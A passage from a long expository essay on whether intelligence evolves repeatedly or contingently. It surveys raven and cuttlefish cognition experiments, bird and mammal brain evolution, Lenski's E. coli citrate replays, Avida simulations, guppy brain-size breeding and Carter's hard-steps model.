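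Critics replied that hiding food might be a specialized skill, and so little evidence of a general ability to plan. In 2021 Piero Amodio, Clayton and others tested whether a related species, the Eurasian jay, anticipates future shortages or just hides more food wherever it has been scarce in the past. In two experiments the jays did neither, and spread their food roughly evenly.

Apes don't store food, so researchers test them with tools. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to get a reward from an apparatus with a tube or a hook. The apes then chose from useful and useless objects, left the room, and returned one hour or 14 hours later. They brought back the right tool more often than expected by chance.

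Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, ran similar experiments on five hand-raised ravens. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so a specialized instinct is unlikely to explain any success. The birds learned to open a box with a stone in one version and to exchange a token for food with a person in the other. They then had to choose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones before the box or the person was available. In the last two experiments, the tray also held a small snack that they could eat at once.

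| Experiment | Useful stone chosen | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute wait | 50 of 56 (89%) | 143 of 144 (99%) |
| 17-hour wait | 17 of 18 (94%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| 15-minute wait, snack on the tray | 31 of 42 (74%) | 41 of 56 (73%) |
| No wait, snack on the tray | 42 of 42 (100%) | 56 of 56 (100%) |

Every raven chose the useful object on its first trial, before the experimenters had rewarded it for saving one. A bird choosing at random would have done so 25 percent of the time, or 20 percent when there was a snack. The ravens were less reliable at using what they had saved, and exchanged about 78 percent of their tokens in the first experiment. One female worked out how to open the box without the stone, which disqualified her from the later tool tests. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that ravens plan as well as apes and that planning evolved independently in corvids.

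Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed that an animal could get similar results without imagining the future at all. In his model, an animal learns the value of an object from whatever comes after it:

change in *w* = *α* × (*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *w* is the learned value of the object, *u*′ and *w*′ are the inborn and learned values of whatever follows it, and *α* is the speed of learning. Lind set *α* at 0.2 and the value of good food at 6. The sight of a person who trades food for tokens rises in value from 0 to 1.2 after one trade, 2.16 after two and about 5.9 after 20. Because the token leads to the person, its value also rises, with a slight lag. The snack is worth only 2. Under the model's choice rule, an animal that values taking the token at 6 and taking the snack at 2 will take the token about 98 percent of the time if those are its only options.

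The real ravens had made 35 trades before the tests began. Lind's simulated ravens scored well in the first experiment, did worse when a snack appeared and were nearly perfect when there was no wait. The model also reproduced the ravens' advantage over the apes, which had received less training. However, the simulated birds did worse with the stone than the real ones and almost never took the snack instead of the token, whereas the real ravens took it in 15 of 56 trials.

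Lind concludes that learning by association may fully explain these results, but this doesn't show that ravens don't plan. He suggests withholding rewards during the tests, so that the animals can't learn from the tests themselves.

Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, argue against always preferring the simpler explanation and say that evidence about an animal's ancestry and ecology should count too. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* adds that chicks can find their way around a barrier without prior experience of such problems. This is a good reason to doubt that association explains all clever behaviour in birds, but it doesn't tell us how ravens choose tokens. It is also unclear how New Caledonian crows use one tool to fetch another. *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New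 Caledonian Crows* does not infer reasoning from this ability, because the crows might be linking simpler learned actions.

This dispute matters for convergence because most animals, including many invertebrates, can learn by association. If that explains the ravens' choices, ravens and apes may both be using an ability inherited from a common ancestor, and planning need not have evolved twice. The best argument against this explanation is that monkeys also learn by association, yet fail such tests, as Kabadayi and Osvath report. But monkeys could fail for other reasons, such as a lack of interest or too little training.

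The evidence for raven intelligence goes beyond planning. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens a set of tests designed for primates, covering areas such as quantities, causes and communication. By four months of age, the birds did about as well as adult apes. However, eight hand-raised birds are a small and unusual sample.

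### Self-control in 36 species, and in cuttlefish

In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published a much larger comparison, covering 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes their two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal had to go round to the end again instead of grabbing at the food through the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal got used to finding food in one place, then watched someone move it and had to search in the new place. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain volume predicted success better than anything else the team tried. Social group size was not a strong predictor.

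Corvids soon proved an exception to the link between larger brains and better self-control. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* found that these birds matched great apes on the cylinder task with far smaller brains. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* found that great tits, whose brains weigh less than a gram, also scored high.

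The A-not-B task is even harder to interpret. According to the corvid study, MacLean's team gave each animal only one trial and did not test nine of the species at all. The task also seems to measure more than self-control, since New Caledonian crows did better after being trained to follow human hands. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis, finds that only anthropoid primates (monkeys, apes and humans) beat chance on the task, and infers that only they have this kind of self-control. But in *Higher eigenvector centrality in grooming network is linked to better inhibitory control*, 86 free-ranging Japanese macaques, which are anthropoids, succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Because macaques failed the task in this setting, birds' failure on it is poor evidence that they lack this kind of self-control.

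Waiting for a better reward is a different kind of self-control. *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments on it in these groups, which it describes as comparable in advanced cognition. *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (Schnell, Boeckle and colleagues, 2021) extends the test to a cephalopod. The cuttlefish could eat one food immediately or wait for one they preferred. Their maximum waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, depending on the animal, which is about as long as some large-brained vertebrates wait.

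The researchers also taught the cuttlefish that one of two signals meant food, then switched the signals. The animals that had waited longest learned best. This result is suggestive, but the correlation could easily be a coincidence. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the study included only six cuttlefish, all juveniles, and the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks* adds that two more refused to take part. Cuttlefish also spend much of their lives sitting still in camouflage and expose themselves to predators when they feed, so they might have evolved patience for reasons unrelated to the tools or social lives of crows and apes.

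Memory is another possible parallel. *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* describes training cuttlefish to expect one kind of prey in one place after an hour, and a preferred kind in another place after three hours. To choose well, a cuttlefish had to keep track of what it had eaten, where, and how long ago. Even old cuttlefish could do this. Clayton and Anthony Dickinson had used the same idea with scrub-jays in 1998, giving them worms that went bad if left too long. These experiments show that jays and cuttlefish can combine the same three kinds of information, but not that either animal relives the past as people do.

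### Neuron counts in living birds

Onur Güntürkün, a neuroscientist at Ruhr University Bochum, told Quanta Magazine that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same things as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. This is partly because birds pack their neurons more tightly. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows. According to *Bird brains*, they found that these birds have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, with a larger share in the forebrain.

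A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, roughly as many as a capuchin monkey, whose brain is several times heavier. This density makes the raven's abilities less surprising but doesn't fully account for them. Humans have about 16 billion neurons in the cortex and chimpanzees an estimated 6 or 7 billion, so if ravens do plan as well as chimpanzees, they do it with about a fifth as many neurons.

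Brains densely packed with neurons also seem to have evolved separately in birds and primates. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* notes that primates have much higher neuron densities than other mammals. It also reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every neuron in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The ratio is 0.98 in songbirds, 0.7 in other birds and only 0.26 in mammals. These groups therefore reached high neuron numbers with quite different proportions. However, parrots and songbirds are each other's closest living relatives, so their dense brains may have evolved only once.

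### The bird pallium and the mammalian cortex

Mammals have a neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers that processes information from the senses and takes part in planning and, in humans, language. Birds lack this sheet, and most of their pallium consists of clumps of neurons, many of them in a large bulge called the dorsal ventricular ridge. In the first half of the 20th century, anatomists concluded from this that birds acted mostly by reflex.

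In the 1960s Harvey Karten, a neuroanatomist at MIT, found that the ridge contains circuits much like those of the neocortex, and argued that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Decades later the Spanish anatomist Luis Puelles found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo's pallium, and concluded that the two structures evolved independently.

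In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues traced nerve fibres in the brains of pigeons and barn owls and found that those in sensory areas form a grid of layers and columns, somewhat like those in the neocortex. *NSF Workshop Report* cites this work as evidence that birds process sensory information in columns as mammals do, even though the overall layout of their brains is very different. The grid can't settle the dispute between Karten and Puelles, because an adult circuit could look like this whether birds inherited it or evolved it independently.

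In February 2025 *Science* published three studies that combined Karten's interest in circuits with Puelles's interest in embryos. In one of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) recorded when and where the neurons of sensory circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice. The finished circuits do equivalent jobs in all three animals, but their neurons form at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain. The researchers infer that the circuits probably evolved convergently, but do not claim to have proved it.

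Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, measured which genes were active in 91,829 cells from adult chickens and looked for matching cells in mice and lizards. Nearly all types of inhibitory neuron (which dampen the activity of other neurons) had a clear match in mice. Many excitatory neurons (which stimulate others) in the hippocampal region, an area important for memory, also had a clear match. Excitatory neurons in most other parts of the pallium had diverged much further.

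Convergence also occurred within the chicken brain. Two parts of the pallium, the hyperpallium and the nidopallium, develop from different regions of the embryo, and their neurons are mostly different until shortly before hatching. Yet in adults they share several types of neuron, and Zaremba and colleagues found few or no differences in gene activity between neurons of the same type in the two parts. Similar cells in two adult brains are therefore not enough to show that the cells had the same origin.

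The third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, by Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues, used deep learning to compare enhancers, stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. It found that the inhibitory neurons of birds and mammals were strongly similar, while the similarities between their excitatory neurons varied more. The neurons of one bird region, the mesopallium, were most like those in the deep layers of the neocortex. Some of these neurons may well descend from cells in the common ancestor.

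| Feature | Probable history |
|---|---|
| Nerve cells | The ancestor of vertebrates and cephalopods already had them |
| The pallium | Early vertebrates had one, and birds and mammals inherited it |
| Most types of inhibitory neuron | Birds and mammals inherited them from a common ancestor |
| Many excitatory neurons of the hippocampal region | Birds and mammals inherited them from a common ancestor |
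| Six-layered neocortex | It evolved in mammals |
| Hyperpallium | It evolved its present form in birds |
| Wiring of the sensory circuits | Birds and mammals probably evolved the resemblance separately |

Marco Grillo, who co-wrote the circuit study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). It is a good comparison, partly because it also shows the limits of independent evolution. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but their wings both evolved from an inherited forelimb. Birds and mammals likewise seem to have evolved their circuits separately, using a pallium and many cell types that they inherited. Maria Tosches, who studies brain evolution at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that there are limited ways to make an intelligent brain, "at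 least within vertebrates".

These studies are about sensory circuits in chickens, lizards and mice, animals not known for planning. The nidopallium caudolaterale, at the back of a bird's forebrain, is more relevant to comparing the abilities of crows and apes. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes it as working much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is central to planning and self-control, although the two lie in different parts of the pallium. Güntürkün (2020) also holds that birds and mammals evolved such areas independently.

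The family tree is good evidence that complex cognition evolved more than once, even if some of its ingredients were inherited. If the common ancestor of birds and mammals had thought like a crow or an ape, then lizards, turtles, most birds and most mammals would all have to have lost that ability. It is much more likely that the ancestor had a modest brain and that a few of its descendants evolved more capable ones.

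### How octopuses differ

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog has in its cortex, but most of them are in its arms. Each arm has a nerve cord and can reach, grip and react to touch with little instruction from the brain. A severed arm can still do some of these things for a while. The suckers taste what they touch. The central brain surrounds the gullet. Its vertical lobe is important for learning and memory but has no counterpart in the vertebrate forebrain.

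Quanta Magazine reports that octopuses escape from aquarium tanks, solve puzzles, open jars and carry shells as shields. Such anecdotes are weaker evidence than controlled experiments, which researchers have run far less often on octopuses than on corvids or apes. But the evidence that intelligence evolved independently of human intelligence is much better for octopuses than for crows, because the common ancestor of octopuses and people passed on nerve cells, some of the genes that build nervous systems and probably simple forms of learning, while crows and people inherited a whole vertebrate brain.

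Octopuses are the best evidence that complex cognition does not need a vertebrate's brain. They also suggest that separately evolved minds could differ considerably. Nobody knows what it is like to control eight arms that partly control themselves, or whether an octopus has a single point of view in the way a person seems to. Biologists often use social life and a long childhood to explain the intelligence of apes and crows. These can't explain octopus intelligence, because most octopuses live alone and many live only a year or two.

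### Powell's case for several origins of mind

In *Convergent minds*, Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton point out that Gould's thesis was mainly about animal body plans. Even if a replay of evolution without *Pikaia*'s line had produced no vertebrates, animals with another body plan could still have evolved minds.

In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), Russell Powell argues that minds evolved at least three times, in vertebrates, in arthropods such as insects, and in cephalopods. Each group evolved senses that locate things at a distance, above all image-forming eyes, and a brain that combines what the senses detect into a world of objects and places. A honeybee that learns the look of a flower and remembers the way back to it has a mind in this sense. The last common ancestors of the three groups had neither complex eyes nor large brains, so the groups probably did not inherit these similarities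 from them.

Powell's case is stronger than a list of clever animals because the three groups have very different bodies, and because Powell explains the repetition: any animal that moves around where there is light can benefit from knowing where things are. As with eyes, though, the case holds only for animals that already have light-sensitive cells and nerve cells.

Powell's argument also doesn't extend to technological intelligence. He counts bees and crabs as having minds, but only one species in the three groups has built a radio. His three origins suggest that minds can evolve repeatedly, but they provide no second example of the ability Mayr and Sagan were arguing about.

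Some researchers doubt that even complex cognition is a single thing that has evolved repeatedly. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* challenges the common assumption that different lineages have converged on a general intelligence, as birds and bats converged on wings. Passing the same test doesn't show that two animals have the same general ability. A raven that saves a token and a cuttlefish that waits for a meal may each be using a skill that evolved to suit its own body and way of life. If so, counting both as origins of "intelligence" would be as coarse as calling both ants and people farmers.

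### What only humans do

Several human abilities are not known to have arisen independently in any other lineage. No other species has a language with grammar, in which speakers can combine words to express an unlimited number of new thoughts. No other species controls fire, writes, or does mathematics with symbols, and none has built up technology over many generations until it was far beyond what any individual could invent.

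Some non-human animals can learn from others what they can't work out alone, which is one of the things cumulative culture requires. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues showed that bumblebees could learn a two-step puzzle from trained bees, although bees left to themselves never solved it. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported a similar result in chimpanzees the same year. But in both studies people had trained the first animals to solve the puzzle, and neither species has produced anything like a growing body of technology in the wild.

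This gap supports part of Mayr's view, since high intelligence still has only one known origin. The animals in this section also weaken the idea that humanlike intelligence evolves readily once a lineage is clever. Cephalopods have had large brains for a very long time, and toothed whales for tens of millions of years, but neither group is known to have evolved humanlike intelligence.

The evidence doesn't support his larger claim that high intelligence is utterly improbable. Corvids, parrots, toothed whales, elephants and cephalopods might count as five independent lineages that evolved complex cognition but never reached the human level. Their failures, like those on Lineweaver's five continents, are evidence against a high chance of reaching that level, but they can't show whether the chance is moderate or tiny.

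The clever lineages that never developed technology may also have lacked something specific. Dolphins have no hands. Octopus mothers usually die around the time their eggs hatch, so they can't teach their young, and knowledge doesn't build up across generations. If obstacles like these kept other clever animals from developing technology, what matters most is how often evolution produces a lineage with none of them, which can't be inferred from the number of clever lineages.

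## Laboratory and digital replays of evolution

Each intelligent lineage evolved only once, so nobody can test how crows or octopuses would have evolved if their past had been slightly different. Biologists can run this kind of test with bacteria. Researchers have since run many small versions of the replay of life that Gould thought was impossible.

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes three experimental designs. In the simplest, researchers start several populations from one bacterium, keep them in identical conditions and see whether they evolve alike. This tests Beatty's unpredictability version of contingency, since nothing differs at the start. In the second, which tests causal dependence, researchers let populations evolve apart and then move them all to the same new environment. The third is closest to Gould's idea. Because bacteria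 survive freezing, researchers can thaw ancestors from different dates and let each evolve again. If later ancestors reach an outcome more often than earlier ones, something that happened in between must have made it more likely.

The longest-running experiment of this kind is Richard Lenski's, which he began in 1988 with 12 identical populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. As Blount (2017) describes in *Replaying Evolution*, someone moves 1 percent of each population into fresh broth containing a little glucose every day, and the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, about 6.6 doublings, by the next day. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample. No bacteria arrive from outside and none exchange genes, so the populations can differ only through mutation, selection and the luck of which cells are transferred.

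All 12 populations now grow much faster than their ancestor and have larger cells. Many have mutations in the same genes, but the exact DNA changes are rarely the same. One population split into two coexisting types, and in 2014 Nautilus reported that no other population had done so. By 2018, researchers had sequenced the DNA of whole populations and found coexisting lineages in many of the others. They don't yet know whether these lineages arose in the same way. An outcome can look unique because nobody has found the other cases, as Vermeij suspected of ancient innovations.

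### Separating adaptation, chance and history

In 1995 Michael Travisano, Lenski and two colleagues measured how much adaptation, chance and history each contributed to an evolutionary outcome. They took one bacterium from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose.

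In a simplified example of the method, founder A starts with a fitness of 0.6 on maltose and founder B with 1.0. At the end, A's three populations score 1.15, 1.20 and 1.25, and B's score 1.20, 1.25 and 1.30. The rise in the overall average from 0.8 to 1.225 is adaptation. Populations from the same founder differ by up to 0.1, which must be due to chance because they had the same history. The gap between the A and B averages has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.05, and any part of the remaining gap that exceeds what chance would produce is the effect of history.

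The real populations behaved much like this. Their founders differed greatly in fitness on maltose, but their descendants ended up with similar fitness. Cell size had little connection with fitness in these conditions, and history and chance affected it more strongly. Selection can therefore erase the effects of history on one trait but not on another in the same organisms. If intelligence is closely tied to survival in many ways of life, it should evolve more like fitness on maltose, but if most species gain little from it, as Mayr suspected, it should evolve more like cell size.

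### The citrate flask

Lenski's broth contains glucose and about 12 times as many molecules of citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. Citrate could also serve as food, but *E. coli* cannot bring it into the cell when oxygen is present. This inability is so reliable that biologists use it to help identify the species.

Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, recounts how one of the 12 populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate. On 25 January 2003, researcher Tim Cooper noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the rest. The laboratory suspected contamination, threw the population away and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. About three weeks later the flask turned cloudy again. The cells were growing on citrate, and they carried mutations found only in that population, so they were not contaminants. The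 first weak citrate users had appeared shortly before generation 31,500. None of the other 11 populations has evolved the ability.

One explanation was that citrate use needed only a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time. The other was that it needed earlier mutations first. In a replay, early and late samples should evolve citrate use equally often if one rare mutation was enough, but only the later samples should have much chance of evolving it if it needed earlier mutations.

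In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested this in three experiments, using earlier bacteria from the same population that could not yet use citrate. In the first, they restarted the daily routine. In the other two, they spread large numbers of cells on plates containing citrate and waited for colonies to grow.

| Experiment | Replays | Replays that produced citrate users |
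|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 4 |
| Second | 340 | 5 |
| Third | 2,800 | 8 |

All four successes in the first experiment came from samples frozen at generation 30,500 or later. If a quarter of the replays had started from samples that late, and the date made no difference, the chance of all four successes coming from them would be less than 1 percent. Across all three experiments, no sample from before generation 20,000 produced a citrate user. Blount also found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, over three times as many as the population had produced in its first 33,000 generations.

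He later identified the mutation that gave the cells their new ability. *E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was switched off when oxygen was present. An accidental duplication placed a copy of the gene next to DNA that is active when oxygen is present, which switched the copy on.

It is less clear what the earlier mutations did. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) investigated why citrate use took so long to evolve. They found that the switched-on gene would have been slightly useful to the original ancestor, but early on, cells that were rapidly getting better at using glucose would have outcompeted any citrate users. Those improvements then made the switched-on gene harmful. It became slightly useful again only after further mutations, and by then competition had slowed enough for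 weak citrate users to survive and improve. On this account, citrate use depended on the population's other genes and on how strong the competition was when the mutation arose.

### How hard was citrate use to evolve?

In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported that they had evolved citrate use in *E. coli* many times, within 12 to 100 generations. They gave the bacteria citrate as their only source of carbon, so any cell that could use it had a large advantage. When they repeated Lenski's procedure but moved the bacteria to fresh broth weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. The glucose runs out within a day, so the longer wait gave cells with extra copies of the citrate gene time to multiply.

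Minnich and Hovde (2025) argue in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that the long delay before Lenski's *E. coli* began using citrate resulted from his choice of strain and had nothing to do with contingency. The protein that brings citrate into the cell also pushes out another useful compound, such as succinate. Their own strain, K-12, can take succinate back up, but Lenski's strain, B, has a broken gene and needs a further mutation to do so. They put the chance of a cell acquiring both this mutation and the one for citrate uptake at about one in 100 trillion, which they think explains the delay.

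Their estimate is compatible with a single success. The 12 populations had produced roughly 30 trillion cells by generation 33,000, so at that rate there was about a one in four chance that at least one citrate user would evolve. But the calculation assumes that a cell in generation 500 was as likely to evolve citrate use as one in generation 30,000, so it can't explain why only the later samples did so in the replays.

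Defenders of the original interpretation reply that the 2016 conditions were too different from those in Lenski's flasks. Blount and colleagues note that the new mutants appeared only under prolonged, intense selection. This reply seems right about Lenski's population, whose replays are direct evidence that its history mattered. Minnich and Hovde are right that citrate use is not intrinsically hard for *E. coli* to evolve. They even suggest that all 12 flasks would probably have evolved it quickly if Lenski had started with K-12. But the outcome would then depend on which strain he chose, and therefore on a gene that one strain had lost long before, which is contingency in Beatty's causal-dependence sense.

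The dispute parallels Mayr's two explanations for why high intelligence is rare, that selection doesn't favour it or that it is very hard to acquire. Citrate use looked very hard to acquire when it evolved in only one flask out of 12, but with stronger selection and a different strain it evolved routinely. Counting failed lineages would not have revealed this. The bacteriologists discovered it by changing the strength of selection, which nobody can do for the history of animals.

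### When outcomes repeat

In a 2018 review, Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species and compared them with field experiments and convergence in nature. They found that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, but less so among populations whose histories have diverged further. Repeatability also depends on what researchers measure. Populations in the same environment usually reach similar fitness, but they differ more in other traits and still more in their exact mutations. Populations that are equally fit in one environment can perform very differently in another.

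Some of the exceptions are large. When five populations of algae evolved in air with extra carbon dioxide, they responded in two very different ways. In another of Lenski's populations, a lineage that was less fit than its rival eventually drove it extinct. When researchers replayed the contest from frozen samples, they found that the less fit lineage tended to win because its genes left more room for large improvements. An observer who judged the two lineages by their fitness at the time would have picked the wrong one. Gould made the same point about the Cambrian animals.

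Field experiments also tend to give repeatable results, but there are few of them. In Trinidad, biologists moved drab guppies to pools without the fish that usually eat them, and within a few generations most males had bright spots. The London Review of Books reports that when other researchers repeated the transfer, the males became iridescent instead. Both groups became more conspicuous, presumably because females prefer showy males. Whether evolution repeated itself therefore depends on whether the trait is defined as brightness or as spots.

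In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues found that the fitness of bacteria depended on both their distant and their recent past, but that only the recent past had predictable effects. A 2024 study, *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism and frequent historical contingency*, found both parallelism and contingency. These are compatible because the researchers call a mutation contingent if it is useful only after certain other mutations. If every population acquires those earlier mutations, every population can go on to acquire the contingent one.

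### Rerunning digital histories

Computer programs can evolve as well. In Avida, a system that Christoph Adami and Charles Ofria helped to create, small programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Researchers can save the complete state of such a world. Restarted with the same sequence of random numbers, it repeats its history exactly, and with a different sequence it becomes a replay of the kind Gould imagined. (Engineers can rerun the training of a neural network in the same way.)

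In 2003 Lenski, Ofria, Robert Pennock and Adami used Avida to study the origin of a complex function called "equals", which compares two numbers digit by digit and reports where they match. The shortest program they knew of that could do this had 19 instructions. Programs earned extra processing time for performing "equals" and also for eight simpler logical operations. "Equals" evolved in 23 of 50 populations. They then ran another 50 populations in which the simpler operations earned nothing, and "equals" evolved in none of them.

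The successful populations built "equals" out of simpler functions, but by different routes, and no particular simpler function was essential. This is a small working example of Sagan's argument that many routes can lead to the same ability. Every route also depended on rewards for intermediate steps, which supports the worry that all the routes may share a requirement. If the steps towards humanlike intelligence are not useful in themselves, having many possible routes may not help.

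Some steps were even harmful at first. Nautilus describes a later Avida experiment in which only four of 50 populations evolved "equals", and all four had earlier carried many mutations that made their programs worse at solving problems. Blount cites another digital experiment in which programs with little history evolved towards many different end states, but became confined to a few as they accumulated history. Repetition can therefore result from history, as Powell and Mariscal argue about Gouldian repetition.

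In Avida, the researchers decide which abilities to reward and by how much. The 23 successes out of 50 depend on those rewards, so they can't be used to estimate how often natural selection would favor the steps towards a complex mind.

### More time and richer environments

Conway Morris believes that all of Lenski's populations would eventually evolve to use citrate, and told Nautilus that "the question is one of time scales". The results don't rule this out. By generation 65,000, the 12 populations had gone through a total of about 750,000 generations without the ability, and one had evolved it. If that rate applied to every population and never changed, a population would need about 300 years of daily transfers on average, and nearly all of them would succeed within a thousand years. But the rate is not constant. Leon and colleagues found that adapting to glucose could make citrate use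 harmful for a time, so a population may become less likely to evolve the ability as time passes.

He also objects that a flask is far simpler than any natural environment. That is true, but it is not clear whether this supports contingency or convergence. A richer environment might offer more ways to reach the same solution or, as Blount and colleagues suggest, more opportunities for populations to diverge.

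The citrate was in the broth from the first day, so the bacteria always had the opportunity to evolve to use it. In nature, evolution often creates the opportunities too, as when the evolution of ants made it possible for other animals to mimic them. Flask experiments can estimate how often a population solves a problem it already faces, but not how often a replay of life would produce that problem. Their founders are also much more closely related than crows and octopuses are. Repeatability declines as founders become more distantly related, but nobody knows whether it keeps declining at the same pace over half a billion years of divergence.

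### Breeding guppies for larger brains

Bacteria have no brains, so the closest anyone has come to replaying the evolution of intelligence is an experiment on guppies. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues reported breeding guppies for brain size relative to body size. They let pairs of fish produce young, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They bred three lines from the offspring of the parents with the largest brains and three from the offspring of those with the smallest.

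After only two generations, brain size differed by about 9 percent between the large-brained and small-brained lines. The researchers then trained fish to find food by telling two symbols from four. Large-brained females learned this better than small-brained females, but males from the two lines did not differ. In a later experiment, large-brained females also survived better in artificial streams containing a predator, but large-brained males did not.

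Guts were about 20 percent smaller in large-brained male guppies and 8 percent smaller in large-brained females, and large-brained pairs had about 19 percent fewer young in their first brood. Researchers later found that large-brained fish also had shorter lives. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and the fish seem to have put less into digestion and reproduction as a result. Lovejoy had this kind of trade-off in mind when he argued that selection would rarely favour large brains. The guppies are better evidence of this trade-off than comparisons between species, because the lines differed only in how the researchers had bred them.

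The speed of the change suggests that brains usually stay small for reasons other than a shortage of suitable mutations. If every two generations of breeding added 4.5 percent, half the difference between the lines, a brain would triple in size in about 50 generations. The human brain took 2 to 3 million years to triple, or at least 80,000 generations. No breeder could sustain the 50-generation pace, because the variation would run out and the drawbacks would increase. Even so, the rapid change fits Mayr's first explanation better than his second, at least for modest increases in brain size. Brains can grow quickly when selection favours larger ones, but in most species it probably doesn't.

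The experiment is less informative about intelligence itself. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether a difference on a single learning test showed that the large-brained fish had better cognition in general. All six lines came from the same stock, and Blount and colleagues point out that populations with shared genetic variation are especially likely to evolve in parallel. The guppies already had vertebrate brains, which the researchers made only slightly larger or smaller. The experiment does not show how often breeding for a bigger brain would produce the specialized speech structures that Lovejoy considered so important.

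## What the timing of evolution on Earth can show

Guppies evolved larger brains in two generations, but life on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a species with humanlike intelligence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out a problem with using that time to judge how hard such intelligence is to evolve: if evolution had needed more time than Earth had, nobody would be here to measure how long it took. He still thought the timing was informative, and concluded that intelligent life is probably very rare.

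### Why our own existence shows so little

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two scenarios. In one, most planets with life produce humanlike intelligence. In the other, only one in 10^1000 does, because it takes extraordinary luck. In both scenarios, every species able to ask how often intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on its own planet, so we can't tell which scenario is true from the fact that we evolved.

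This observation selection effect already weakened Mayr's count of species, and it applies to everything our evolution required. If intelligence needs complex cells, all observers will find complex cells in their ancestry, however unlikely those cells were to evolve. The effect also undermines the first of Sagan's two curves, because Earth's timetable is at best typical of planets that produced observers.

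Carter compared the time evolution would typically need to produce intelligence with the time a planet stays habitable. He saw no reason for them to be similar, since one depends on biology and the other mostly on how fast a star burns its fuel. If evolution typically needed far less time than was available, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically needed far more, most planets would run out of time. On the few where intelligence did evolve, it would have to appear within the habitable period and would often appear late, as it did on Earth. As *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* explains, our late arrival therefore rules out a typical wait much shorter than Earth's habitable lifetime but is consistent with one much longer.

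### The hard-steps model

Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear about it only if they succeed. On average the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. In Hanson's example of a success, they took about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The times for the two easy locks reflect their difficulty, but the times for the other three are nearly the same, although their averages range from 1 to 100 hours. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take about as long as these three in the successful attempts.

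Carter's hard steps are like the three difficult locks. Suppose that a step happens at a constant rate λ, so that the average wait is 1/λ. The chance that it happens within a habitable period T is 1 − e^(−λT), which is close to λT when the step is improbable. If n such steps could happen in any order, the chance of completing them all would be about λ1T × λ2T × ... × λnT. But if each step has to follow the one before, only one of the n! possible orders will do (n! is 1 × 2 × ... × n). An improbable step is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the period, so all the orders are equally likely, and the chance becomes:

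chance of completing all n steps ≈ (λ1 × λ2 × ... × λn) × Tⁿ / n!

*Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* likewise argues that chained steps are harder to complete than independent ones.

On the planets that succeed, the n steps are timed like moments picked at random from the period and then sorted. These moments divide the period into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. Step k is therefore expected at kT/(n + 1), and the time left after the last step averages T/(n + 1).

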